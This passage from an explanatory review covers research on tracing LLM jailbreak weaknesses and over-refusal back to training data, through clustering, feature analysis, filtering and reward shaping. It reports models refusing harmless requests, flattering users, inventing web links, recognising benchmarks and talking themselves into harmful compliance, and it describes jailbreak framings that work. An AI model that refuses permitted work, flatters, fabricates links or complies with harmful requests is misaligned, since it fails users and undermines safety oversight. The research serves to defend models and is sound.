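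The influence of the model that wrote the responses may also help explain why dropping four models' responses worked so well for OLMo 2. Removing everything a model wrote takes out its blatant examples and its mild ones, including mild ones that no ranking would flag. Removing the same number of pairs at random from the other 16 models instead would show how much of the 84% reduction came from the choice of models and how much from the size of the cut.

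## Clustering failures and training examples to find patterns

Xiao and Aranguri could search OLMo 2's preference data because they already knew which pattern to look for, namely compliance with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. Another auditor might have only a set of jailbroken responses and not know what they have in common. Clustering, which groups similar items, can suggest the pattern.

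### Why auditors group failures

A single failure has too many possible causes for an auditor to know which training data to check. Suppose a model writes a defamatory message when a request in Spanish asks for it as dialogue for a play, in at most 100 words. The cause could be the subject, the language, the fictional frame, the word limit or chance. If 40 failures on different subjects and in different languages all involve a word limit, there are far fewer likely causes. The auditor can then look up the training examples with word limits and check what kind of response they teach.

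The prompts that the model refused are as important as the failures, because both are needed to calculate failure rates. Suppose 300 of 1,000 harmful test prompts contain a word limit, and the model complies with 60 of those 300 (20%) and 35 of the other 700 (5%). Prompts with a word limit then succeed four times as often. If the model had complied with 20% of both groups, 60 failures would still contain a word limit, but the word limit would not help explain them.

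An audit based on clusters usually goes through these steps:

1. Collect failures. The auditor samples several responses to each test prompt and keeps the prompts on which the model fails.
2. Represent them. A program converts each failure into numbers or labels, so that it can measure how alike two failures are.
3. Cluster them. One common algorithm, *k-means*, starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups settle.
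4. Describe the clusters. A person or a language model reads examples from each one and names what they share.
5. Match them to the data. The auditor looks for training examples with the same property.
6. Test the match. The auditor changes those examples, retrains the model and measures the failures again.

K-means always returns *k* groups, even if the data has no natural groups, and a language model can give almost any group a plausible name. A named cluster is therefore only a hypothesis until the auditor has matched it to training data and retrained the audited model.

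### How the representation changes the clusters

The same failures can form quite different clusters depending on how the auditor represents them. Take four invented failures:

| Failure | Subject | How the prompt asks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fraud | With a word limit |
| B | Fraud | As part of a story |
| C | Defamation | With a word limit |
| D | Defamation | As part of a story |

Suppose an auditor has four failures to cluster. A and B are about fraud, and C and D are about defamation. The prompts for A and C use a word limit, and those for B and D use a story. If a representation places the two subjects three units apart and the two ways of asking one unit apart, A is one unit from B and three from C. An algorithm looking for two clusters will then group A with B and C with D. The auditor would conclude that the model is weak on fraud and defamation, and would read the training examples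 about those subjects. If the representation ignores the subject, A is zero units from C and one from B. The clusters are then "word limit" and "story", and the auditor would read different training examples.

A standard text embedding turns a whole prompt into one list of numbers that mixes subject and wording. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) embedded whole training prompts and found the two hard to separate. Their clusters became much more useful when a language model first broke each prompt into short descriptions of single properties.

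*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) grouped about 105,000 jailbreak tactics from real chat logs into roughly 5,700 clusters. The clusters described tactics, such as inventing a fictional scenario or assigning the model a persona, so requests for very different harms could fall into the same cluster. The paper did not use the clusters to trace a model's failures back to examples in its training data.

### Tracing a failure through its properties

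Murray and colleagues attempted this tracing for misplaced behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests, but not for jailbreaks. They start from the premise that developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate datasets, each with its own purpose. A model can mistake an incidental feature of one dataset for a cue. If the coding problems use formal language, for example, the model may learn to respond to formal language with code. In principle, a model could learn a cue to comply with harmful requests in the same way.

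Their first tool, SURF, searches for failures and needs only the ability to send prompts to the model. The auditor writes a rubric describing the unwanted behaviour. SURF draws on a large list of prompt properties, such as "The query is in Russian", which the researchers extracted from the Tülu 3 SFT data. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts that each combine up to five properties, the target model answers them, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 100 for how badly they violate the rubric. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each property *a* a weight:

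$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is the score of a kept prompt *j* and *A<sub>j</sub>* is the set of properties used to write it. A property used in three kept prompts scoring 90, 80 and 70 has a weight of 240, while one used in a single kept prompt scoring 95 has a weight of 95. The next round samples properties in proportion to these weights, so the search concentrates on combinations that have already caused failures. Separate searches tend to settle on different combinations, so the researchers typically ran 15 in parallel.

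The researchers applied SURF to Tülu 3 and six commercial models from late 2025, and counted how many of the 75 final prompts for each model produced a genuine violation. For the rubric on refusing harmless requests, the share was 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, 97% for Tülu 3, 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures greatly exceed the rate of over-refusal in normal use because SURF searches for prompts that cause failures. But when the researchers reworded the top prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version, the model still failed tens of percent of the time for most of the behaviours they tested.

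The second tool, TURF, searches the SFT data for the source of a failure. Before the search, a language model writes ten descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each response. K-means then groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, putting similar ones such as "informal tone" and "casual register" together.

When the auditor gives TURF a failure, one language model describes the response without seeing the rubric, and another picks the descriptions most responsible for the violation. These steps are separate because a model that could see the rubric tended to repeat it, with descriptions like "didn't follow instructions". TURF then retrieves the 1,000 most similar response descriptions from the training data and counts how many of their examples belong to each prompt cluster. The suspected trigger is the property of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

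In one case, Tülu 3 responded with unrequested code when questions used elaborate vocabulary. The cluster for formal and elaborate vocabulary contained 831 of the 1,000 retrieved examples. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

TURF doesn't adjust its counts for how common a property is in the training data, which makes rare triggers look weaker than they are. For example, Tülu 3's responses sometimes attribute other companies' models to Ai2. The cluster of questions about a model's creator accounted for only 212 of the 1,000 retrieved examples, but the full data contains just 220 prompts about Tülu's identity among 940,000. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 0.2 such prompts, so they were roughly 900 times as common among the retrieved examples as in the full data. An auditor looking for a small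 group of harmful examples should compare each property's frequency in the retrieved examples with its frequency in the full data. Otherwise, a common but irrelevant property could easily outrank the real trigger.

### Retraining on a cluster

The most convincing result in *Chunky Post-Training* concerns CoCoNot, one of the three collections behind Tülu 3's safety data. About 250 of its 11,000 prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, and the training responses correct the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject the premise of such questions even when it is true. For example, when asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he did not invent it.

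Murray and colleagues retrained the model with varying numbers of these corrections and of new examples in which the premise was true. Removing corrections and adding true premises each reduced the rate of false denials. In every version, the model still rejected false premises more than 90% of the time. The problem was therefore as much a gap in coverage as a fault in any example. Each correction was accurate, but the data had too few questions of the same form with true premises. Tülu 3's developers had fixed over-refusal similarly, by adding harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

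The researchers also repeated the experiment without the rest of CoCoNot, and the model's general tendency to contradict users fell, so examples outside the cluster had evidently contributed too. This is a problem for any audit that retrains on a single cluster, because other examples in the data may also contribute to the behaviour.

Clustering is sometimes unnecessary. SURF found that Tülu 3 refused ordinary questions about the iPhone 13, and a plain text search turned up several training examples in which the assistant refused to give confidential details about that phone. The model had apparently associated the product name with refusal. This kind of search works when the trigger is a distinctive word, but it would help much less if the trigger were formal vocabulary.

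Later training did not remove the cues that Murray and colleagues tracked from SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, in ways the researchers could not predict. The cues also persisted in the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3. It therefore makes sense to trace a finished model's behaviour back to SFT data, but TURF searched only that data, so it could not have found the OLMo 2 weakness, which first appeared during DPO.

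### Clustering test prompts and training pairs together

For OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri tried representing prompts by how training changed the model's response to them. They took random DPO training pairs and random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, this time without selecting the prompts for harmfulness. They then computed the same activation differences as for their probe, between the two checkpoints' answers to each prompt and between the two responses in each pair.

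They then calculated the cosine similarity between every prompt and every training pair, which gives a grid with prompts as rows and pairs as columns. They sorted the rows and columns with *Ward's method*, which starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. Blocks of high or low similarity in the sorted grid show which prompts changed in the direction that certain training pairs encourage or discourage.

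Two of the clusters contained harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered. In one, the matching training pairs marked compliance as the preferred response, which pushed the model towards its new behaviour. In the other, the pairs marked refusal as preferred, but the model learned to comply. The data thus contained both kinds of pairs, and those favouring compliance had the stronger effect on these prompts. Other clusters reflected changes in formatting and longer greetings.

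The clusters were less specific than the weakness the researchers had already found, because they mixed harmful requests with and without a formatting instruction. Xiao and Aranguri say they do not claim that the technique alone would have rediscovered the original pattern. It would have alerted an auditor that DPO had made the model more compliant and pointed to some of the responsible pairs, but the auditor would still have had to work out that a word limit made the difference. The retraining that removed most of the weakness did not test these clusters, because it relied on rankings of the training pairs and of the models that generated them.

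### Splitting activations into features

Part of the trouble is that an activation combines everything about a response. If one answer is compliant, long and full of bullet points, and the other is a short refusal, the difference between their activations reflects all of these at once. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, published in June 2026, Bhalla and colleagues tried to separate them with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network trained to rebuild an activation *h* from a few items in a long list of directions:

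$$h \approx b + \sum_{g} a_g d_g$$

Each *d<sub>g</sub>* is a direction the autoencoder has learned, called a *feature*, *a<sub>g</sub>* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant vector. Training forces nearly all of the *a<sub>g</sub>* to be zero, which encourages each feature to represent something specific, such as apologies or a religious subject. The autoencoder had about 65,000 features, of which around 128 were active at a time. On the Dolci preference data, which it had not trained on, its reconstructions accounted for 83% of the variance in the original activations.

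Single features are often too narrow to be useful. For example, bold text may have separate features in different formats. The researchers therefore grouped features that tended to be active on the same texts into 814 clusters. They then built two ways to search the roughly 260,000 preference pairs in Dolci, one starting from responses and the other from prompts.

The *feature-conditioned* pipeline starts from responses. For each pair, it adds up each feature cluster's activity across both responses, ignoring which one the label prefers, and uses the totals to sort the pairs into 512 groups. Ignoring the label avoids circular reasoning, because groups formed by what the labels favour would be expected to show consistent preferences. Two pairs about the same subject land in the same group even if one label prefers refusal and the other compliance. The pipeline checks which behaviour the labels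 in each group tend to favour only after the groups are formed.

For pair *i* and feature cluster *m*, with *R<sub>m</sub>* as the set of features in the cluster, it calculates

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|} \sum_{g \in R_m} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_{i,g} > 0.01] - \mathbf{1}[r_{i,g} > 0.01] \right)$$

where *c<sub>i,g</sub>* is the share of tokens in the preferred response on which feature *g* is active, and *r<sub>i,g</sub>* is the share in the rejected response. Suppose a cluster of ten features represents refusal. If one of them passes the 1% threshold in the preferred response and eight do in the rejected one, the result is (1 − 8)/10, or −0.7, so the label counts strongly against refusal.

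The pipeline averages these values within a group of pairs and subtracts the average for all the other pairs. If the average for refusal is −0.5 in a group about crime fiction and −0.1 elsewhere, the difference is −0.4, which means the labels in that group discourage refusal more strongly than the other labels do. The subtraction is necessary because some patterns run through the whole dataset. For example, preferred responses may be longer in general, which makes many features look preferred in every group.

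Pairing 814 feature clusters with 512 groups gives about 417,000 combinations, and some will show large differences by chance. The researchers split the data in half and kept a combination only if the difference had the same sign in both halves. This filter is weak because pure noise would pass it about half the time. Their default ranking is stricter because it uses the smaller of the two differences, so effects that are large in both halves rank highest.

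The *prompt-conditioned* pipeline groups features that occur in the same prompts, and separately groups features whose activity differs in similar ways between preferred and rejected responses. It then selects the response pairs whose prompts most strongly express a given prompt cluster, and tests whether their labels favour some kind of response more than the labels on other pairs do. An auditor can use this to find the situations in which a dataset rewards a behaviour. For example, a dataset might favour refusals overall but still favour compliance when the request is framed as a story.

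### How well the clusters predicted training

Both pipelines make predictions before training. To check them, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much the activity of each feature cluster changed. For the feature-conditioned pipeline, the predicted and observed changes had an R² of 0.9, meaning a straight line through the predictions accounts for 90% of the variation in the observed changes. For the prompt-conditioned pipeline, R² was 0.58.

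The high R² of 0.9 describes the average case across hundreds of feature clusters, many of which concern formatting or tone. It does not measure how well the pipeline predicts a particular jailbreak weakness. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the model had trained on the same prompts or similar ones. Jailbreaks usually depend on how a prompt presents a request, which the less accurate pipeline is meant to capture. The researchers attribute its lower score partly to small clusters. Many contain about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

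Goodfire's announcement of the research reports only the 0.9. In it, Goodfire also argues that features work better than embeddings, which combine every aspect of a text, and better than having a language model read the data, because its output is only a guess about what another model will learn. The point about embeddings agrees with what Murray and colleagues found when they embedded whole prompts. But the published validation compares the two pipelines only with each other, so it does not show that either predicts better than the alternatives. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it has built the method into Silico, a platform for companies that develop models, and invited readers of the announcement to sign up for early access.

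### What the pipelines found in Dolci

The feature-conditioned pipeline flagged groups of pairs that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests, and the prompt-conditioned pipeline found a cluster of prompts for taboo or illicit fiction. In some pairs, the prompt uses fiction to excuse a request, for example by describing a world without ethical rules or casting the model as a villain.

Goodfire describes a test prompt that asked for illegal weapon modifications as background for a thriller. Before DPO, the model refused and suggested something else, but afterwards it tried to help. A single example cannot show that the fictional pairs caused the change, but it matches the pattern in the training data, which gives an auditor good reason to test those pairs.

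Ai2 points out in its account of the audit that developers already knew to test for harmful compliance, so for this problem the clusters helped mainly by locating suspect training examples. The clusters also revealed changes that nobody had thought to measure. After DPO, the model was more likely to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, recognise which benchmark a question came from, and invent web links when people asked for resources on sensitive subjects.

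### Repairs on four models

Bhalla and colleagues tested repairs on all four of their models, aiming to keep the benefits of DPO without the loss of refusals. They chose which pairs to change using a refusal direction rather than the clusters. For each model, they computed this direction as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then scored every response by how strongly it expressed the direction. Filtering removed the 5% of pairs (about 13,000 in Dolci) in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the preferred one. Reward shaping used the same scores to reduce the reward for compliance.

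The table shows each model's average rate of harmful responses across several safety tests, many of which use jailbreaks, and the share of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks that it answered. A good repair lowers the rate of harmful responses and keeps the share of harmless requests answered high.

| Model | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | DPO with 5% of pairs removed | DPO with reward shaping |
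|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful responses | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Harmful responses | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful responses | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 90.0% | 100% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
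| Tülu 3 70B | Harmful responses | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |

Reward shaping reduced harmful responses the most in every model. But every model except Olmo 3.1 32B answered fewer harmless requests after reward shaping than after SFT, and far fewer than after ordinary DPO. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that reward shaping fairly consistently avoided adding refusals of harmless requests. A smaller adjustment to the reward might better balance reducing harmful responses with answering harmless requests, since the results for the two smallest models use the strongest setting the researchers tried.

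Filtering looks better here than the researchers' summary suggests. In all four models, it reduced harmful responses to the SFT level or lower, and the model answered more harmless requests than it had after SFT. Neither repair lowered accuracy on general tests by more than about one percentage point compared with ordinary DPO. They do not report a run that removed 5% of the pairs at random, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on choosing the right pairs.

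The experiment also doesn't show how much the fictional pairs contributed, because it selected pairs using a refusal direction. The selected 5% probably includes many fictional pairs, along with other pairs in which compliance was preferred to refusal. Measuring the cluster's own effect would require removing only its pairs and retraining.

Activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations during training, gave uneven results. Steering on the preferred responses cut harmful responses to 5.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 17.9% in Tülu 3 70B. Steering on the rejected responses instead brought the larger model down to 8.8%. The researchers also tried *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt. This is meant to make the model connect the behaviour with the instruction and drop the behaviour when the instruction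 is absent. It did not consistently improve refusal, and the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

In an earlier test, the researchers altered about 5% of the SFT and preference data to plant odd habits in Llama 3.1 8B. One was bringing up goblins, which then appeared in about half of the model's responses on a set of general tests. Inoculation prompting, activation steering and reward shaping all reduced the planted habits substantially. Deleting the offending words from the training data worked less well for habits that affect a whole response, such as cheerfulness. Goodfire presents the goblins as proof that its method can find a known fault and fix it. The experiment mainly supports the claim that the method can fix one, because the researchers built their goblin detector from examples written to show the habit.

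### Repairs that failed

The four narrower behaviours from the prompt-conditioned pipeline were much harder to fix. For these, the researchers did use some of the clusters to select data. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 prompts for each behaviour. Lower numbers are better.

| Behaviour | After SFT | After DPO | DPO with pairs removed | DPO with best reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark a description refers to | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
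| Peculiar fan fiction, scored by a judge | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 (by cluster), 3.83 (by keyword) | – |
| Invented web links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Flattery about physics questions, scored by a judge | 1.32 | 2.18 | – | 1.80 |

Deleting the cluster of benchmark questions did not make the model worse at naming benchmarks, and deleting the fan-fiction cluster did not reduce the fan fiction. Both scores rose slightly, probably by chance. To reduce invented links, the researchers removed all 9,732 pairs whose preferred response matched a text search for web addresses. This reversed only about 15% of the increase in invented links, though it was the one statistically significant improvement. Reward shaping reversed a little under half of the increase in flattery.

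The researchers think that these behaviours are linked to others. For example, a model might learn to flatter physics enthusiasts partly from pairs that reward a warm tone in general. Their formatting experiments show how this can happen. When they trained the model not to use more bold text, it often used fewer tables and emoji too, because the detector for bold text partly detected decorated text in general. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features had fewer side effects but removed less of the targeted formatting, perhaps because each feature covered only some uses of that formatting.

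Deleting a cluster may also be a poor way to test whether it matters, as it was in Google DeepMind's experiments. Nobody has published a test that replaces each preferred response in the Dolci clusters with a refusal or a plainer answer. Goodfire calls targeted rewriting of the data a promising next step.

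## Harmless-looking fine-tuning data that weakens refusal

The pairs that ranked highest in the audits of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 were recognisably bad, since they rewarded a model for answering requests it should refuse. Refusal can also weaken after fine-tuning on data that contains nothing harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank, but begins to explain after brief training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. When the model is instead trained for the same amount on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refuses.

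A content filter would not predict the difference, because it estimates whether an example's text is harmful, and both datasets contain ordinary, harmless text. The effect on refusal depends on how training on that text changes the model, which can vary from one model to another.

Most of the studies below tested their models with plainly worded harmful requests, so a high attack success rate means that a user no longer needs special wording to get a harmful answer.

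### Which harmless examples do the damage

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on benign data could weaken refusal. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples responsible. They used keywords to remove harmful entries and refusals from Alpaca and a similar dataset, Dolly. They then ranked the remaining examples by similarity to a few known harmful ones, comparing either the model's activations (*representation matching*) or gradients (*gradient matching*).

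For each ranking, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100 examples and tested it on the 520 AdvBench requests. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with none of these requests. The table shows attack success rates averaged over five runs, where an attack counts as successful only if a judge gave the answer the highest harmfulness score.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
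| Top 100 by representation matching | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Top 100 by gradient matching | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the harmless Alpaca examples did about as much damage.

Gradient matching worked only because it also subtracted each example's similarity to refusals of the same harmful requests. Similarity to harmful text evidently reflects many features unrelated to harm. Without the subtraction, fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples produced an attack success rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% from the top 100. With the subtraction, the rate for the lowest-ranked examples was 3.8%.

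Lists and mathematics were common among the selected examples. Every top Alpaca example from representation matching had a list or bullet points, and 32 of the top 100 from one version of gradient matching were calculations or unit conversions. To test whether the formats themselves mattered, He and colleagues trained on 100 randomly chosen list examples, which gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and on 100 mathematics examples, which gave 56.3%. When they rewrote the responses in a random set of examples as lists, keeping the subject matter the same, the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. One possible reason is that a list starts with a number where a refusal would start with an apology, so the model learns to open its answers differently.

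The finding about mathematics does not hold in general. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven newer chat models with LoRA, three times on each dataset. Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs, but GSM8K did so only in OLMo 2 13B, where the increase was 23 to 35 points. Chance also had a large effect, since runs that differed only in random seed ended up as much as 26 points apart.

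The effect also depends on the training method. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, from 6% to about 75%. With LoRA, 100 examples left the rate at 2.4%, though 5,000 raised it to 44.8%. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so it damaged much more than refusal. An auditor can't certify a dataset as safe from its contents alone, because the result also depends on the model and the training method.

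### Scores that carry over to other models

Developers often use the same fine-tuning data for several models, so an auditor would like a score that works for all of them. The examples that He and colleagues selected with Llama 2 transferred to other models to some extent. Training Llama-3-8B on the Alpaca examples chosen by representation matching gave an attack success rate of 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 49.3% and 34.2%.

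Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, combined scores from three source models to make them less specific to any one. In each source model, DataShield picks the layers with the most influence on refusal. It then records activations for harmful requests paired with unsafe answers, and for the same requests paired with safe ones. From each set it extracts the 16 directions that account for most of the activations. For a training example with activation *h* and a set of directions *U*, it calculates

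$$\phi(h, U) = \frac{\lVert U^\top h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

which is the share of the activation's squared length that lies along those directions. The risk score is φ for the unsafe directions minus φ for the safe ones, averaged over the three models. If the shares are 0.60 and 0.45, for instance, the score is 0.15.

DataShield can remove the 20% of examples with the highest scores. It can also divide the responses into short segments and mask the riskiest 20%. The masked text stays in the example but is excluded from the loss, so the model doesn't learn to produce it. An activation carries information from all the earlier text, so harmless words after a risky phrase would also score highly. To avoid this, the segment score measures how much the risk rises from one token to the next.

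Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models that had played no part in the scoring. The table gives attack success rates averaged over these models, two training datasets (Alpaca and Dolly) and two benchmarks (HEx-PHI and HarmBench).

| Change to the training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 48.0% |
| Remove 20% of examples at random | 42.4% |
| Remove examples by gradient matching | 29.6% |
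| Remove examples by SOT, the best earlier filter | 23.7% |
| Remove examples by DataShield | 15.1% |
| Mask 20% of the response text at random | 47.1% |
| Mask tokens by TOSS, an earlier method | 43.8% |
| Mask segments by DataShield | 14.9% |

Neither version of DataShield reduced general usefulness by more than about one percentage point. TOSS did much worse than DataShield, partly because it marks tokens and models split text into tokens differently. With TOSS on Dolly, the average attack success rate was 25.4% when the model to be trained scored the data, and 44.9% when another model did. DataShield's filter also beat the earlier filters when only the earlier filters had access to the target model.

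Comparing safe and unsafe directions was as important here as in gradient matching. Without filtering, Qwen3-4B trained on Dolly had an attack success rate of 34.6% on HEx-PHI. Filtering only by closeness to the unsafe directions raised the rate to 37.8%, while filtering by the full score, which also uses the safe directions, lowered it to 7.6%.

These results don't establish how much of the removed data looked harmless. The main comparison includes no ordinary content classifier, and one example of a risky segment contains the word "bomb". *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that content moderation flags examples in some datasets that earlier studies treated as benign. Part of DataShield's success may therefore come from removing text that a content filter would have caught. The 20% was a fixed setting for the comparison, not an estimate of how much of the data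 was risky.

### When the sound of an example matters

Speech offers a clearer case of risk that a text filter can't detect. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) studies models that answer spoken questions. An encoder turns the sound into numbers and passes them to a language model. A harmless recording can resemble a harmful one in its words or in its voice and rhythm.

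The researchers ranked harmless spoken questions by how close they were to harmful prompts according to several encoders, each sensitive to different properties. They then fine-tuned three models on the closest quarter of the data and tested them on spoken versions of the AdvBench requests.

| Training data | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
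| Random quarter | 5.4% | 13.9% | 5.2% |
| Closest by the model's own encoder | 58.1% | 14.8% | 30.1% |
| Closest in meaning | 87.1% | 20.2% | 9.4% |
| Closest in sound | 34.6% | 2.9% | 23.5% |

For Kimi-Audio, closeness in meaning predicted the most damage. For Qwen2.5-Omni, closeness in sound predicted more damage than closeness in meaning did. For Audio Flamingo 3, the examples closest in sound made the model safer, and the most damaging ones were close under an encoder that combines words and sound (21.4%).

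Roh and colleagues attribute the pattern to architecture. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the encoder's output and loses vocal detail, while Qwen2.5-Omni passes it on with little change. This is plausible, but three models are too few to test it properly. The measurements also look noisy. Under random selection, Kimi-Audio's attack success rate was 5.4% with a quarter of the data, 2.9% with half and 32.7% with three quarters. The jump to 87.1% is probably too large to be chance, but some of the smaller differences may be chance. All the harmful test prompts came from one speech synthesiser, so closeness in sound may partly reflect similarity to that synthetic voice.

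The researchers also trained the models on written transcripts of the recordings closest in meaning, which kept the words the same and changed only the form of the data. Audio Flamingo 3 complied with 2.1% of harmful requests after training on the transcripts, compared with 20.2% after training on the recordings. Qwen2.5-Omni showed the opposite pattern, with 16.4% for transcripts and 9.4% for recordings. A filter based on transcripts would give both versions the same score.

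Fine-tuning on the quarter of the data *furthest* in meaning from harmful prompts left two of the models at 3.3%, below their starting rates, but Qwen2.5-Omni reached 5.2%, the same as with random data. Starting each conversation with an instruction to refuse harmful requests was more dependable, and brought AdvBench rates close to zero in all three models.

### Reasoning models that argue themselves into complying

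Training on mathematics or code can weaken refusal in another way if it teaches a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that such models often invent an excuse for a harmful request. For instance, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though the user had said nothing to suggest this.

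The researchers tested a range of open reasoning models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Attack success rates were below 5% before reasoning training and between 60% and 95% after it. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 2 on a five-point harmfulness scale, so these rates include fairly mild answers. Invented excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful cases, so they explain only part of the increase.

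Searching the training data for such excuses would have found nothing in at least one case. The s1.1 models were trained on only 1,000 science and puzzle problems, in which Yong and Bach found no phrases such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical". The models could still recognize the requests as harmful, classifying between 95% and 99% of them as unsafe when asked directly.

To test whether the excuses contributed to compliance, the researchers took 102 responses from s1.1-7B and stopped the reasoning at an excuse. They had the model rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, then compared how the two versions affected the model's activations. The excuse moved the model towards compliance by 3.1 units and lowered its internal measure of harm by 2.9. The replacement changed both by 0.2 or less. Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse also made the model refuse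 more often. These results are evidence that the excuses help cause compliance, at least in this model.

As a remedy, Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with only 50 added examples of safety reasoning from STAR-1, a public dataset. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well on mathematics and science as before. The added examples mainly made the model less likely to act on its excuses, since about 37% of its safe responses still contained one.

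This repair has limits. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested another reasoning model with STAR-1 training. The model refused every harmful aim that the text stated directly, but was less reliable when it had to infer the aim from scattered fragments. Reasoning data can also limit the harm from fine-tuning. Roh and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose less when they trained audio models on data with reasoning steps, because the models sometimes began to comply and then corrected themselves.

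### Forgetting what is harmful, or refusing less

After benign fine-tuning, a model might comply with more harmful requests because it can no longer recognise them. Or it might still recognise them just as well but refuse them less often. The attack success rate would be the same in both cases, but the first would require teaching the model again to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the second would require restoring the link between recognition and refusal.

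Cao and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. For each of eight chat models, they trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on benign data. They measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests were at the end of the user's request and again just before the model began its answer. They divided each distance by the corresponding distance in the original model, so a value of 1 means no change.

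The value at the end of the request was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The median just before the answer was 0.38 in versions whose harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points, and 0.87 in the others. The requests that a model answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

This is good evidence against forgetting. It also contradicts Roh and colleagues' untested claim that fine-tuning a text model overwrites both detection and refusal. The result is less clear on requests from other sources, where the probes were already weaker and the median at the end of the request fell to 0.84 in versions that had lost refusals. Probes also show only what information is present, not whether the model uses it or whether the change just before the answer causes the loss of refusal.

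Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. That would be surprising if the model had to relearn what counts as harmful. Starting the model's answer with an apology also lowered the rate, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version. This is weaker evidence that the model still recognized harm, because a model might refuse almost any request once its answer starts with an apology. Testing the same opening on harmless requests would show whether recognition of harm played a part.

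They also copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying those from the final layer restored 96.9% of the fine-tuned model's preference for refusing, and they conclude that the failure happens in that layer. But the only step after the final layer converts its output into next-token scores, so copying that output would restore nearly all of the preference regardless of where the failure began.

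Another possible cause is a minority of examples whose gradients conflict with refusal, but these explain only part of the damage. Gradient matching is used to find such examples. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples with the *least* conflict, and the attack success rate was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Across two ways of measuring conflict and three versions of the model, the attack success rate after training on low-conflict sets was always at least 52%, and in one case it was higher than after training on random examples. Conflict therefore affects how bad the damage is, but removing the worst examples would not have prevented it under this kind of training.

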